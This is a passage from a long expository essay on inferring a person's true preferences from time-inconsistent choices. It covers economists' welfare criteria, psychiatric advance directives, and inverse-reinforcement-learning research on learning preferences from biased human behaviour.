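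Infante and colleagues argue that this amounts to picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that nobody has given a psychological account of how such an agent reasons. They follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in arguing that coherent choices need a psychological explanation as much as incoherent ones do.

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who is exactly like Joe but with unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But they know of no argument that there must be a procedure for turning those facts into a single ranking. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, SuperReasoner breaks no rule by taking whichever is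 at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference to discover.

Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the rational agent with System 2, as some economists might. System 2 is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic System 1. They argue that automatic processes evolved first and that reflective ones may mainly support them, so we can't assume that reflection alone would produce complete and consistent preferences.

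This criticism is strongest when the person has never expressed the preference that the economist attributes to him, as in the cafeteria. The runner, however, forms his preference every evening and would give something up to act on it. Infante and colleagues allow that a model of two competing systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. But given their argument, nobody can defend the evening plan just by claiming that it comes from the real person and that the morning choice comes from faulty machinery around him.

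The dispute continues. Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) questions three criticisms he found in the article by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying them. Their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. According to Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), the critique has not persuaded users of purification, who usually deny that it commits them to an inner rational agent. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020), Thoma finds Sugden's critique powerful and rethinks how economists could measure welfare without paternalism.

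### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel wanted a standard that requires no claims about true preferences. They count option A as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any admissible condition of choice. A condition is a feature of the decision, such as its timing or the default option, that may affect what someone picks but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to the value of the options. Hunger doesn't count as a condition, because it changes what eating a snack is like.

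If we instead treat a run chosen on Monday and a run chosen on Tuesday as different things, the man never contradicts himself. But a run the planner chooses for him is then a third thing, and his own choices give the planner no guidance about it.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, and that every other ranking that never overrules a choice distinguishes fewer options. The table applies their ranking to runs that each take the man 6 units of effort.

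| Benefit of the run | Evening choice | Morning choice | Bernheim and Rangel | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stay in bed | Stay in bed | Staying is better | Staying is better |
| 8 | Run | Stay in bed | No ranking | Running is better |
| 9 | Run | Run | Running is better | Running is better |

They rank the run above staying in bed only when he would go without help. Their standard therefore can't justify a fine, or any other device that changes what he does, unless somebody first excludes one of his choices.

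The gaps grow when a decision unfolds over time. The sophisticated woman in the cinema example used her coupon on a film worth 3 because she foresaw that she wouldn't hold out for the one worth 13. She chose the worst film while the best was still available, so Bernheim and Rangel can't rank the best film above the worst. They prove that in the β–δ model, one plan beats another only if it still wins when its payoffs are multiplied by β once for every period of delay. With a β of ½, three periods of delay reduce the value of the best film from 13 to 1.6, which is less than 3. They suggest that with a β of 0.95 and periods of a day, their ranking may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

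Excluding the man's morning choice gives the long-run verdict on whether he should go running, and excluding his evening choice reverses it. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't decide which to exclude. Asking the man which choice should count doesn't help, because he would have to answer before Tuesday morning, and his answer would be another choice made in advance. Asking him which of his answers should count leads to a regress.

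Bernheim and Rangel therefore turn to evidence other than people's choices, and propose excluding decisions in which people misperceived their options or wrongly predicted the consequences. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, though they know which side the traffic comes from, and nobody concludes that they want to be hit. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards. The system malfunctions when users encounter cues associated with the drug, so Bernheim and Rangel disregard choices made when those cues are present.

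This test doesn't automatically favour the calm decision. It excludes the woman's after-lunch decision to lock up the snacks, because she misjudged how hungry she would be. It doesn't exclude the runner's decision to stay in bed, because he is right about the 6 and the 8 both times.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, such as a single contract that fixes spending for every year. When someone can shift spending freely between dates, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the first moment, with β included. Her preference at that moment determines the best plan because she can choose between plans that differ in their first day only before that day is over, and nobody can observe how she would weigh it afterwards. It doesn't mean she is wiser at the start. If the first moment is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion.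 This restriction doesn't resolve the case of the morning run, because the man's decision on Tuesday also settles his whole plan at once.

### Claims between selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, which weakens with time. He described a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. The boy treats his older self much as he might treat a stranger. Parfit suggested that great imprudence like this may be morally wrong, as harming other people is.

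That is a reason to protect the older man from the boy. But if the older man is to some extent another person, the boy also has less right to bind him. The connection between earlier and later selves hardly weakens over a single night, so Parfit's argument has little bearing on the runner and far more on decisions that affect someone decades later.

Parfit also imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit land. He signs a document giving it to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the young one. Her obligation depends only on her having promised the young man, whether or not he judged better. The friend in Schelling's lectures, who has promised to frustrate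 you later, faces the same problem.

Jon Elster's work on Ulysses suggests a reason for siding with the patient self: people plan ways to control their impulses but not ways to defeat their self-control. This contrast is real but not sharp, since smokers hide spare packets from themselves and others, and Kivetz and Simonson's account of indulgence also involves planning. Even if only the patient self planned strategically, that wouldn't make it right about what is worth having.

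George Ainslie, whose work on impulsiveness Laibson drew on, described willpower in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) as bargaining between a person's successive states, each of which is in control for a time. He did not give either the patient or the present self authority over the other. In his account, people adopt personal rules and treat each choice as a test of whether they will keep the rule later. Suppose the runner believes that whether he runs or stays in bed today, he will do the same tomorrow. Today's run is worth −0.4 to him and tomorrow's is worth 1.4, for a total of 1, so he gets up.

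In that case the morning ranking has changed, and nobody has overruled it. On Ainslie's account, what someone endorses may be a rule they can keep at both times. He also warned that such rules can become rigid and compulsive, so sticking to one doesn't prove that a person still approves of it.

### Patients who bind themselves in advance

These questions have practical consequences in psychiatry. A psychiatric advance directive is a document someone writes while well to govern their treatment in a later mental health crisis. It may list medicines to use or avoid, name a preferred hospital, and appoint someone to make decisions. It usually takes effect when clinicians or a court find that the writer can no longer decide about treatment. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, goes further and asks clinicians to provide treatment even if the writer objects at the time.

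Minnesota passed the first American statute on psychiatric advance directives in 1991, and about half of the states now have one. Washington State's law lets people choose whether they will be able to revoke their directive while incapacitated. The Netherlands introduced a specific provision for self-binding directives in 2008. The main obstacle to self-binding is that the law may respect the person's later refusal. The formalities of contract law are easier to satisfy. Bryan and colleagues note that a commitment contract needs only some benefit for the party enforcing it, even a token one such as a peppercorn.

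This is especially awkward in bipolar disorder. Many people with the condition would like treatment as soon as a manic episode begins, before they spend their savings or wreck a marriage. At that stage they may still understand what the doctor tells them, so in many places their refusal is legally valid. The directive then can't take effect until they have done some of the damage.

As with other commitment devices, more patients want a directive than complete one. In a survey of more than 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities, Swanson and colleagues (2006) found that only 4–13% had completed a directive, but 66–77% said they would want one if they had help. In a trial that same year, 61% of patients who were offered a session with a trained helper completed one, compared with 3% of the others. Much of the gap therefore came from the difficulty of the paperwork, so low take-up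 was a poor measure of what patients wanted.

Patients' later views give the directives some support. Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed psychiatric patients on admission and again some weeks after discharge. About half of those who had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital later said that they had needed it, while the other half hadn't changed their minds. Very few patients changed their minds in the other direction. But patients who had felt coerced were generally not grateful, even when they now agreed that they had needed hospital. Agreeing that the treatment was necessary is a weaker endorsement than approving of how it was imposed.

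Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in Britain with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% were in favour and 12% were against. Most of those in favour said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Some opponents said that their thinking when unwell was still valid, and others worried about human rights or about how a directive would work in practice. The respondents had chosen to take part, and most had never used such a directive, so the 82% may not hold for patients in general.

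Those in favour appealed to the better conditions under which they would write the directive, and it was incidental that they would write it first. Clinicians can also check their claim against evidence other than the two conflicting choices, such as the course of earlier episodes and what the patient said after each one. Bernheim and Rangel require this kind of outside evidence, and the runner has none against his morning choices. The neutrality argument for the long-run criterion and the argument from error also depend on the conditions of judgement, so they fail wherever the earlier judgement was the distorted one. Parfit's promise and Bernheim and Rangel's result about the first moment do give weight to timing itself. A clinician who has promised to follow a directive may owe the patient something for that reason alone, but a promise is weak justification for holding down someone who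 understands the treatment and refuses it.

Critics also object to the test of capacity. In 2014, the United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities stated that the person who writes a directive should decide when it takes effect, and that this should not depend on a finding that they lack mental capacity. This rule would allow treatment early in a manic episode if the writer had asked for it. But the committee also opposes letting others decide against a person's will, so it isn't clear what should happen if the writer then refuses treatment.

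Directives can also refuse treatment. Nancy Hargrave, who had been a patient at Vermont's state hospital several times, signed one refusing all psychiatric medication. A Vermont law let the state ask a court to override such directives for people it had committed to hospital, once doctors had followed them for 45 days. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the law discriminated against people with mental illness, because the state did not override other patients' directives in the same way. If a doctor follows directives that ask for medication but overrides equally considered ones that refuse it, he is relying in both cases on his own judgement of what is good for the patient.

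## Inferring preferences by modelling the lapses

A psychiatrist can ask patients, while they are well, how they want to be treated when ill, but a shopping service usually has only a record of purchases, including those its customers regret. To infer customers' long-run preferences from that record, it needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how preferences produce actions.

The usual behavioural model assumes that people choose the best option apart from random slips. It makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λ × value), a rule called softmax. A person with a λ of 0 picks at random, and a person with a very large λ almost never slips. Suppose the smoker buys cigarettes on 19 evenings out of 20. The odds of buying are then 19 to 1, so λ × (value of buying − value of not buying) must equal the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9. Since λ can't be negative, buying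 must be worth more to him than not buying. The learner must therefore treat the one evening without cigarettes as the error, because under this rule nobody picks the worse of two options more than half the time.

Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe them as still assuming that people maximise their expected reward. The largest published application they know of estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. The assumption is fairly safe there, since few people choose a route because of a lapse in self-control.

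### A planner that can give in

Evans and colleagues kept the softmax rule but changed how the simulated person values an action. They add the action's immediate utility, U, to the value of whatever the person expects to do next:

value of action a in situation s at delay d = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action a′ at delay d + 1

Here d is how far in the future the action is, and k is the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. To use the formula, the person has to predict her own next action. A naive person predicts it using the delay d + 1, so she assumes that she will still see the options from today's distance. A sophisticated person predicts it using a delay of 0, which is the delay both kinds of people face when they act. In the computer program, the two differ only in the delay passed to one function.

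### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues applied this to a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The first branch is close to the starting point, and the second is beside the direct route to the café. Alice, who is naive, sets off along the direct route and ends up in the second donut shop. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the second donut shop, and eats at the café.

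Each restaurant gives utility both on arrival and one step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting but bad for the person. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, the café is worth nothing on arrival and 12 a step later, and k is 1. The table shows how the options look from the starting point and from outside the second donut shop.

| Option | Value at the start | Value outside the second donut shop |
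|---|---|---|
| Nearby donut shop (2 steps) | 1.33 | – |
| Second donut shop (3 steps) | 0.90 | 6 |
| Café, direct route (5 steps) | 1.71 | 3 |
| Café, detour (6 steps) | 1.50 | – |

At the start, Alice likes the direct route to the café best and expects to walk past the donut shop on the way. Once she is outside the shop, the donut is worth twice as much to her as the café. Beth foresees that she would give in on the direct route and get a donut worth 0.90, so she takes the detour. Without the detour, Beth would go straight to the nearby donut shop. If the café were worth more than 24, she would take the direct route, knowing that she could resist.

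### Running the planner backwards

The program observes only the walk and infers what kind of person would have taken it. Evans and colleagues describe a person by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her k, her λ and her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). They start by treating all values within set limits as equally likely. The program then calculates how probable the walk is under each combination of values and uses Bayes' rule to update that combination's probability. This method is called Bayesian inverse planning.

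A simplified version has only two possible people. One loves donuts and makes a mistake at each decision with probability 0.1. The other is a naive café-lover who follows the path the model predicts with probability 0.9 at each decision. Alice passed up the nearby donut shop, then turned into the second one. The donut-lover would do this with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because passing the first shop would be a mistake. The naive café-lover would do it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

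Suppose the learner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice is the naive café-lover. After the walk, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.81) / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 0.69.

If the prior probability that Alice loves the café is only 5%, the same calculation gives 0.32, so she probably loves donuts. The walk is still nine times as likely for a café-lover, but that isn't enough to overcome the low prior. If Alice took the same walk the next day, the probability would rise from 0.32 to 0.81, because a donut-lover would rarely make the same random mistake twice.

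But a donut-lover who didn't know about the nearby branch would take the same walk every day, so Evans and colleagues include beliefs in the model. Beth's detour is also ambiguous if it passes the noodle shop when the shop is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If the learner is confident that she thought it was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains the walk, but if she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

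With full knowledge of the restaurants, the program inferred that Alice was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must like the café more than donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them. In the numerical example, the café has to be worth between about 9.3 and 24. Below that range she would have gone to the nearby donut shop, and above it she would have walked on to the café.

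### Donuts twice, the café once

Evans and colleagues then gave the program data on three lunches by the same person. She ate donuts at two and took Beth's detour to the café at the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.64) that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as random error, which also made its predictions of her next lunch vague.

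A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on the starting assumptions, since it rose when Evans and colleagues made very erratic behaviour less likely in advance. The important difference between the models is that only one allows a person to choose one option more often than another while wanting it less.

In this program, a person "prefers" the restaurant with the higher total utility after all discounting is removed. This definition presupposes that the patient self should have authority, which is disputed. It also goes further than the long-run criterion, which removes β but keeps δ. The difference between the two hardly matters for a walk to lunch, but with retirement savings, the program's definition would treat a woman who steadily cares less about later years as if she cared about all of them equally.

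### How people interpret the same walks

Alice is a fictional figure on a grid, so the program's conclusions can't be checked against her real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead ran three experiments to test whether people draw the same conclusions as the program.

In the first, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier lunches that suggested she liked the café. They were told that she knew the area, and they rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. They found it less plausible that either woman wanted variety, a long walk or simply a donut.

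In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the person knew the area. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The program and the participants agreed on the three best explanations for each walk, but temptation was no longer the favourite. Explanations based on false beliefs (not knowing there was a closer branch) or ordinary tastes (liking the second branch more) did better. Evans and colleagues point out that the temptation explanation works only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, which counts against it.

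In the third experiment, 54% of the 50 people who saw the three lunches concluded that the person preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Participants also knew what donuts are, and most people have heard of someone trying to eat fewer of them, but the program had no such information. The agreement shows that the program's inferences seem reasonable to people, not that they are right, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

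### When lapses are more informative than good choices

A lapse can narrow down someone's preferences more than sensible behaviour does. In the numerical example, a person who doesn't discount at all takes the direct route and eats at the café whenever it is worth more than 2, the total value of a donut, so her choice shows only that lower bound. Alice's lapse shows that the café is worth between 9.3 and 24, provided that the learner already knows she is naive and has a k of 1.

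Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this effect systematically. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and later value, and altered one part of it at a time to simulate people who were short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse or noisy, or who discounted future rewards hyperbolically. They gave a learning algorithm the type and strength of each person's bias and had it estimate the person's rewards from up to 30 actions.

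In 20 small, randomly generated worlds, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each. The learner did worse at many other strengths, particularly extreme ones.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who was merging into traffic and had one of four sets of priorities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the priorities were, but one who planned only three or five steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. When the paper's scores are converted to probabilities, the learner typically gave the true priorities a probability of about 50% after watching the three-step driver, 44% after the five-step driver and 25%, which is no better than guessing,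 after the seven-step driver.

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. All the people in the study were simulated, because an experimenter can't check the learner's answer against a real person's true rewards.

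### Learning the bias from data

If a wrong assumption about the bias does so much harm, a learner could try to discover the bias instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

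Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, including naive and sophisticated discounters like Alice and Beth. Behaviour alone can't separate a person's bias from their rewards, so one version of the network first saw tasks where the rewards were known, and another assumed that people plan fairly well. Learning the bias gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network's planning errors lost far more than learning the bias gained. They concluded that learners would need to combine data with what is already known about human biases. Better networks may have reduced the loss since then.

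Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider people whose mistakes fade as they gain experience. They prove that some methods can recover such a person's rewards, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their assumption fits someone learning a new job better than it fits the smoker, who gets no better at keeping to his Sunday plan with experience.

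### Estimating the discount function

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, propose a method for inferring how a person discounts from the moments at which she switches from one action to another, assuming the rewards are already known. Both actions must be equally valuable to her when she switches, so the method searches for the discount function that makes them equal at every observed switch. It recovered roughly the right function in two simulated tasks, one about saving and one about moving towards a small or a large reward. They did not test it on human choices.

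They interpret discounting as the risk that a reward will disappear before it arrives. If the risk is constant but unknown, each day without a disaster is evidence that the risk is low, and averaging over the possible risks gives a hyperbolic curve. Their simulated saver spends at first and starts to invest later, once the risk seems smaller. They call this a preference reversal, but she could have predicted it and planned for it from the start. In Halevy's terms, her preferences are not stationary, but they are time-consistent. The method as it stands would not describe the smoker, whose impatience returns at full strength every evening.

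Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, want automated investment advisers to learn a client's tastes and time preferences together. In their model, the client can give extra weight to particular dates, such as the year when a child's college fees are due. They prove that, under certain conditions, her investment and spending decisions would reveal both her utilities and these weights, but the algorithm they test assumes exponential discounting. Because they treat the accumulated discount as part of the client's situation in their theory, she sticks to her plan and there are no lapses to explain.

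Only one of these attempts tries to separate β from δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) uses data on the choices sophisticated people make over time. Its method also requires factors that change a person's future prospects without changing what she enjoys now. With two such factors, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ can fit the data. In practice, the product β × δ is easy to estimate but the separate values are not, because β and δ affect choices in almost the same way.

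The man with the morning run shows why. He stays in bed with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, but he would also stay in bed with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.7, which shrink the next day's benefit by the same amount. A record of his mornings can't distinguish the two cases, but a record of his evening plans can, because in the second case he would never plan to run (0.7 × −6 + 0.49 × 8 = −0.28).

Abbring and colleagues therefore suggest basing the estimates on reversed choices, or on people's willingness to restrict their own options. They knew of no model of this kind that formally used that willingness to identify β. A learner that did so would also face the problems of using commitment as evidence, such as the gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less.

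### Using language models to suggest explanations

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible explanations in advance, which is practical for a few restaurants but not for a person's whole life. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose hypotheses about what someone wants and to estimate how likely each action would be if a hypothesis were true. The method then applies Bayes' rule with ordinary arithmetic.

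In one test, a person could eat at a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. He walked until he could see that the Japanese one was closed, then turned round and ate at the Chinese one. The most sensible reading is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Using GPT-4o, the combined method gave this hypothesis, one of 20 on the list, a probability of 48.4%. When Gelpí and colleagues asked the same model directly for the probabilities, it gave 1.2%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that he liked Chinese food best, which is the same mistake as concluding that the smoker wants to smoke. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better without help.

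The experiment covered false beliefs and tastes but not lapses. When the Japanese restaurant was open and he still turned back, Gelpí and colleagues identified three hypotheses that fit his behaviour: he was choosing at random, his choice depended on his plans after lunch, or he wasn't picky and took what was convenient. Someone who had resolved to eat Japanese food but gave in to a craving for noodles would have taken the same path. Bayesian inference can attribute that path to temptation only if temptation is among the hypotheses.

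Language models seem to have learned many of the reasons for people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that when asked to explain a choice in text, they reliably give reasonable explanations that suit the subject. The method it describes attaches a plain-language label to each preference it infers. If the system infers that a smoker values cigarettes, he could read that label and correct it, which would give the system evidence that purchase records don't contain.

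But models trained on human writing may also misread people's preferences from their behaviour. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that they do, and that they copy biased choices even when those choices don't reflect what people want. It suggests that scientific papers describing human biases might strengthen the same biases in models trained on them. If so, a language model trained on thousands of studies of relapsing smokers could still favour the explanation that a smoker buys another packet because they like to smoke.

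## What behaviour cannot reveal to a learner

The program that watched Alice and Beth walk to lunch considered only a limited range of explanations for their behaviour. Evans and colleagues had it assume, for example, that a meal gives utility only on arrival and one step later. Without such limits, a learner with unlimited observations of a person's behaviour can fail to work out what they want, even if it knows exactly how they discount, whether they are naive and how often they slip. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

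### Joining a gym

In their example, someone can buy a gym membership, which costs 1, or go home, which is worth 0. After buying it, they can go home or exercise. Exercising has a value of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with a k of 1, so a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third.

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

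What they do depends on how they handle the conflict. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership, since paying 1 for nothing is worse than just going home. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so buys the membership and exercises. All three would do the same thing if they discounted exponentially.

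Skalse and Abate allow for mistakes by using the softmax rule, under which behaviour depends only on the differences between the values of the available actions.

### Two members who behave alike

Suppose Clara is naive and has the rewards in the example. Dina is also naive, but she likes owning a membership for its own sake. She slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | Clara | Dina |
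|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying, when she decides whether to buy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Value of exercising, when she decides whether to exercise | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and goes home | −1 | 1 |

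When Clara decides whether to buy, she expects to exercise, which adds 2 to the value of buying. Dina expects to go home, which adds nothing. Both therefore value buying at 1 more than going home, and exercising at 1 less. If λ is 1, each buys the membership 73% of the time and, after buying it, exercises 27% of the time. Watching them for longer gives a learner more precise estimates of these two percentages, but doesn't help it tell Clara and Dina apart.

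But a contract that made Clara exercise after joining would raise her total by 14, while the same contract would lower Dina's by 1. An adviser that assumed both were like Clara would push Dina to do something she has no reason to do.

Clara and Dina behave alike only because they are naive. If they were sophisticated, Clara would usually stay away and Dina would usually still join. Clara would then be indistinguishable from someone who dislikes paying for a membership, dislikes exercise by 1 and gets no benefit from it.

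### How general the problem is

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person determines their rewards only up to a form of potential shaping. Two sets of rewards differ by potential shaping if, in every situation, switching from one to the other changes the value of all the available actions by the same amount. For Clara and Dina the amount is zero at both choices. It is 30 after they exercise, but by then they can only enjoy the benefit, so they make no choice that could reveal the difference.

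*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers had already proved the equivalent result for people who discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate could not extend their own result to resolute people, whose valuations depend on how long ago they made their plan.

Clara has many other doubles. One gets 20 more than Clara does for buying the membership and 40 less for whatever she does next, whether she exercises or goes home. When she decides whether to buy, the 40 is one step away and counts for half, so it cancels the 20. Once she has bought, the 40 lowers both options equally, so it doesn't affect her choice. She behaves exactly as Clara does, but her undiscounted total from buying and exercising is −7 instead of 13, so she would do better never to join.

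The same trick works very widely. Skalse and Abate show that for any rewards a person might have, some other set would produce identical behaviour but a different best plan for somebody who discounts differently. Their result has three conditions:

- The environment must be episodic, meaning that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the total value of a plan can be infinite under hyperbolic discounting.
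- Before the end, there must be at least one situation that the person's own actions make more or less likely. Almost every environment has one.
- The two discount functions must differ in how much the next step counts relative to the present. For Clara this ratio is 1/2, and for someone who doesn't discount it is 1.

If the ratios are equal but the weights on later steps differ, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environments.

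In the β–δ model, a person weights next period's utility by β × δ relative to the present, while the long-run criterion weights it by δ. These weights differ for anyone with present bias, so their behaviour alone is not enough to identify the plan that is best for them by the long-run criterion.

The problem arises whenever a learner observes choices made with one set of weights and wants to know the best choice under another. This includes cases without self-control problems, such as when the learner wants to advise a steady but impatient person as if she were patient. Predicting what Clara will do at this gym is easy.

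The theorem doesn't imply that the alternative rewards are plausible. Hardly anyone gains 20 from buying a membership and then loses 40 whatever they do next, so a learner could reasonably ignore that possibility. But many people resemble Dina, and a learner that assumed this member was not like her would be relying on a view about what people tend to want, which it did not get from watching the member.

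### The observation that would separate them

Suppose the gym now requires members to book one step ahead and doesn't allow cancellations. Booking is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to Clara and −1/2 + 0 = −0.5 to Dina. With a λ of 1, Clara books 88% of the time and Dina 38%, so the learner can soon tell them apart.

It can also work out their rewards. Let x be the reward for exercising and y the later benefit. The learner knows λ and the discount function, so it can convert each percentage into a difference in value. For Clara,

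x + y/2 = −1 (deciding on the spot)

x/2 + y/3 = 2 (deciding one step ahead)

The only solution is x = −16 and y = 30. Replacing the 2 with Dina's −0.5 gives x = −1 and y = 0. Asking them at sign-up whether they intend to exercise would also tell them apart, if they answered honestly.

Booking works because the learner sees the same rewards at a different distance in time. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that doesn't matter, such as whether every reward is doubled, from ambiguity that disappears once the learner has watched the person in enough different environments. They give a method that needs surprisingly few. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find that two environments are typically enough, and that these may differ in their discount rates. *Identifiability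 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two people who want the same things in the same environment and differ only in how they discount.

Those results assume exponential discounting, but the man with the morning run resembles such a pair, because he weighs the same rewards differently when he plans in the evening and when he acts in the morning. The comparison fails if he mispredicts his tastes, since the learner would then treat the mistake as part of what he wants.

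### When the learner doesn't know the bias

A learner can infer Clara's rewards from her bookings only if it already knows how she discounts future rewards. Otherwise, it has to infer both her goals and her biases from the same choices.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which choices cannot reveal whether a user is biased. In its model, a user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates and learns from the results. An observer sees only the picks. Suppose the user mistakes a third of all failures for successes. Options that succeed 40% and 70% of the time then seem to her to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed at those rates. An observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that she is biased or unbiased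 will still think so after a million choices.

The observer can learn more by interfering if the user has confirmation bias, meaning that she discounts bad results more heavily the surer she already is. The observer makes her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while the biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. A user who overlooks some of her successes still perceives failures correctly, so this test doesn't expose her bias. The test also means deliberately giving people bad results, which the model treats only as a fixed penalty per failure. And Biechy and colleagues study a bias in how people perceive results, so their theorems don't directly cover someone who perceives results correctly but gives too much weight to the present.

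Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume a learner that knows what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The learner has to infer both from the behaviour, but any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into the same behaviour.

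At least five accounts fit the smoker:

1. He wants to quit, but gives in to present bias.
2. He enjoys smoking enough to make it worthwhile, and he plans perfectly.
3. He wants nothing, and mechanically follows a list of what to do in each situation.
4. All he wants is to do whatever he does at each moment, and he always succeeds.
5. He wants the opposite of what the first account says, including illness, and he plans in a way that reliably defeats his own aims.

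Plans and regrets separated Clara from Dina, but they don't help here. The smoker's Sunday resolutions, and the packets he puts down the waste disposal, are also behaviour, so each account has a planner that produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from the kind that goes away when a learner sees more environments. Whatever a machine does on the smoker's behalf, he might have a reward function under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that no collection of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be.

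### Choosing the simplest account

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help either. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

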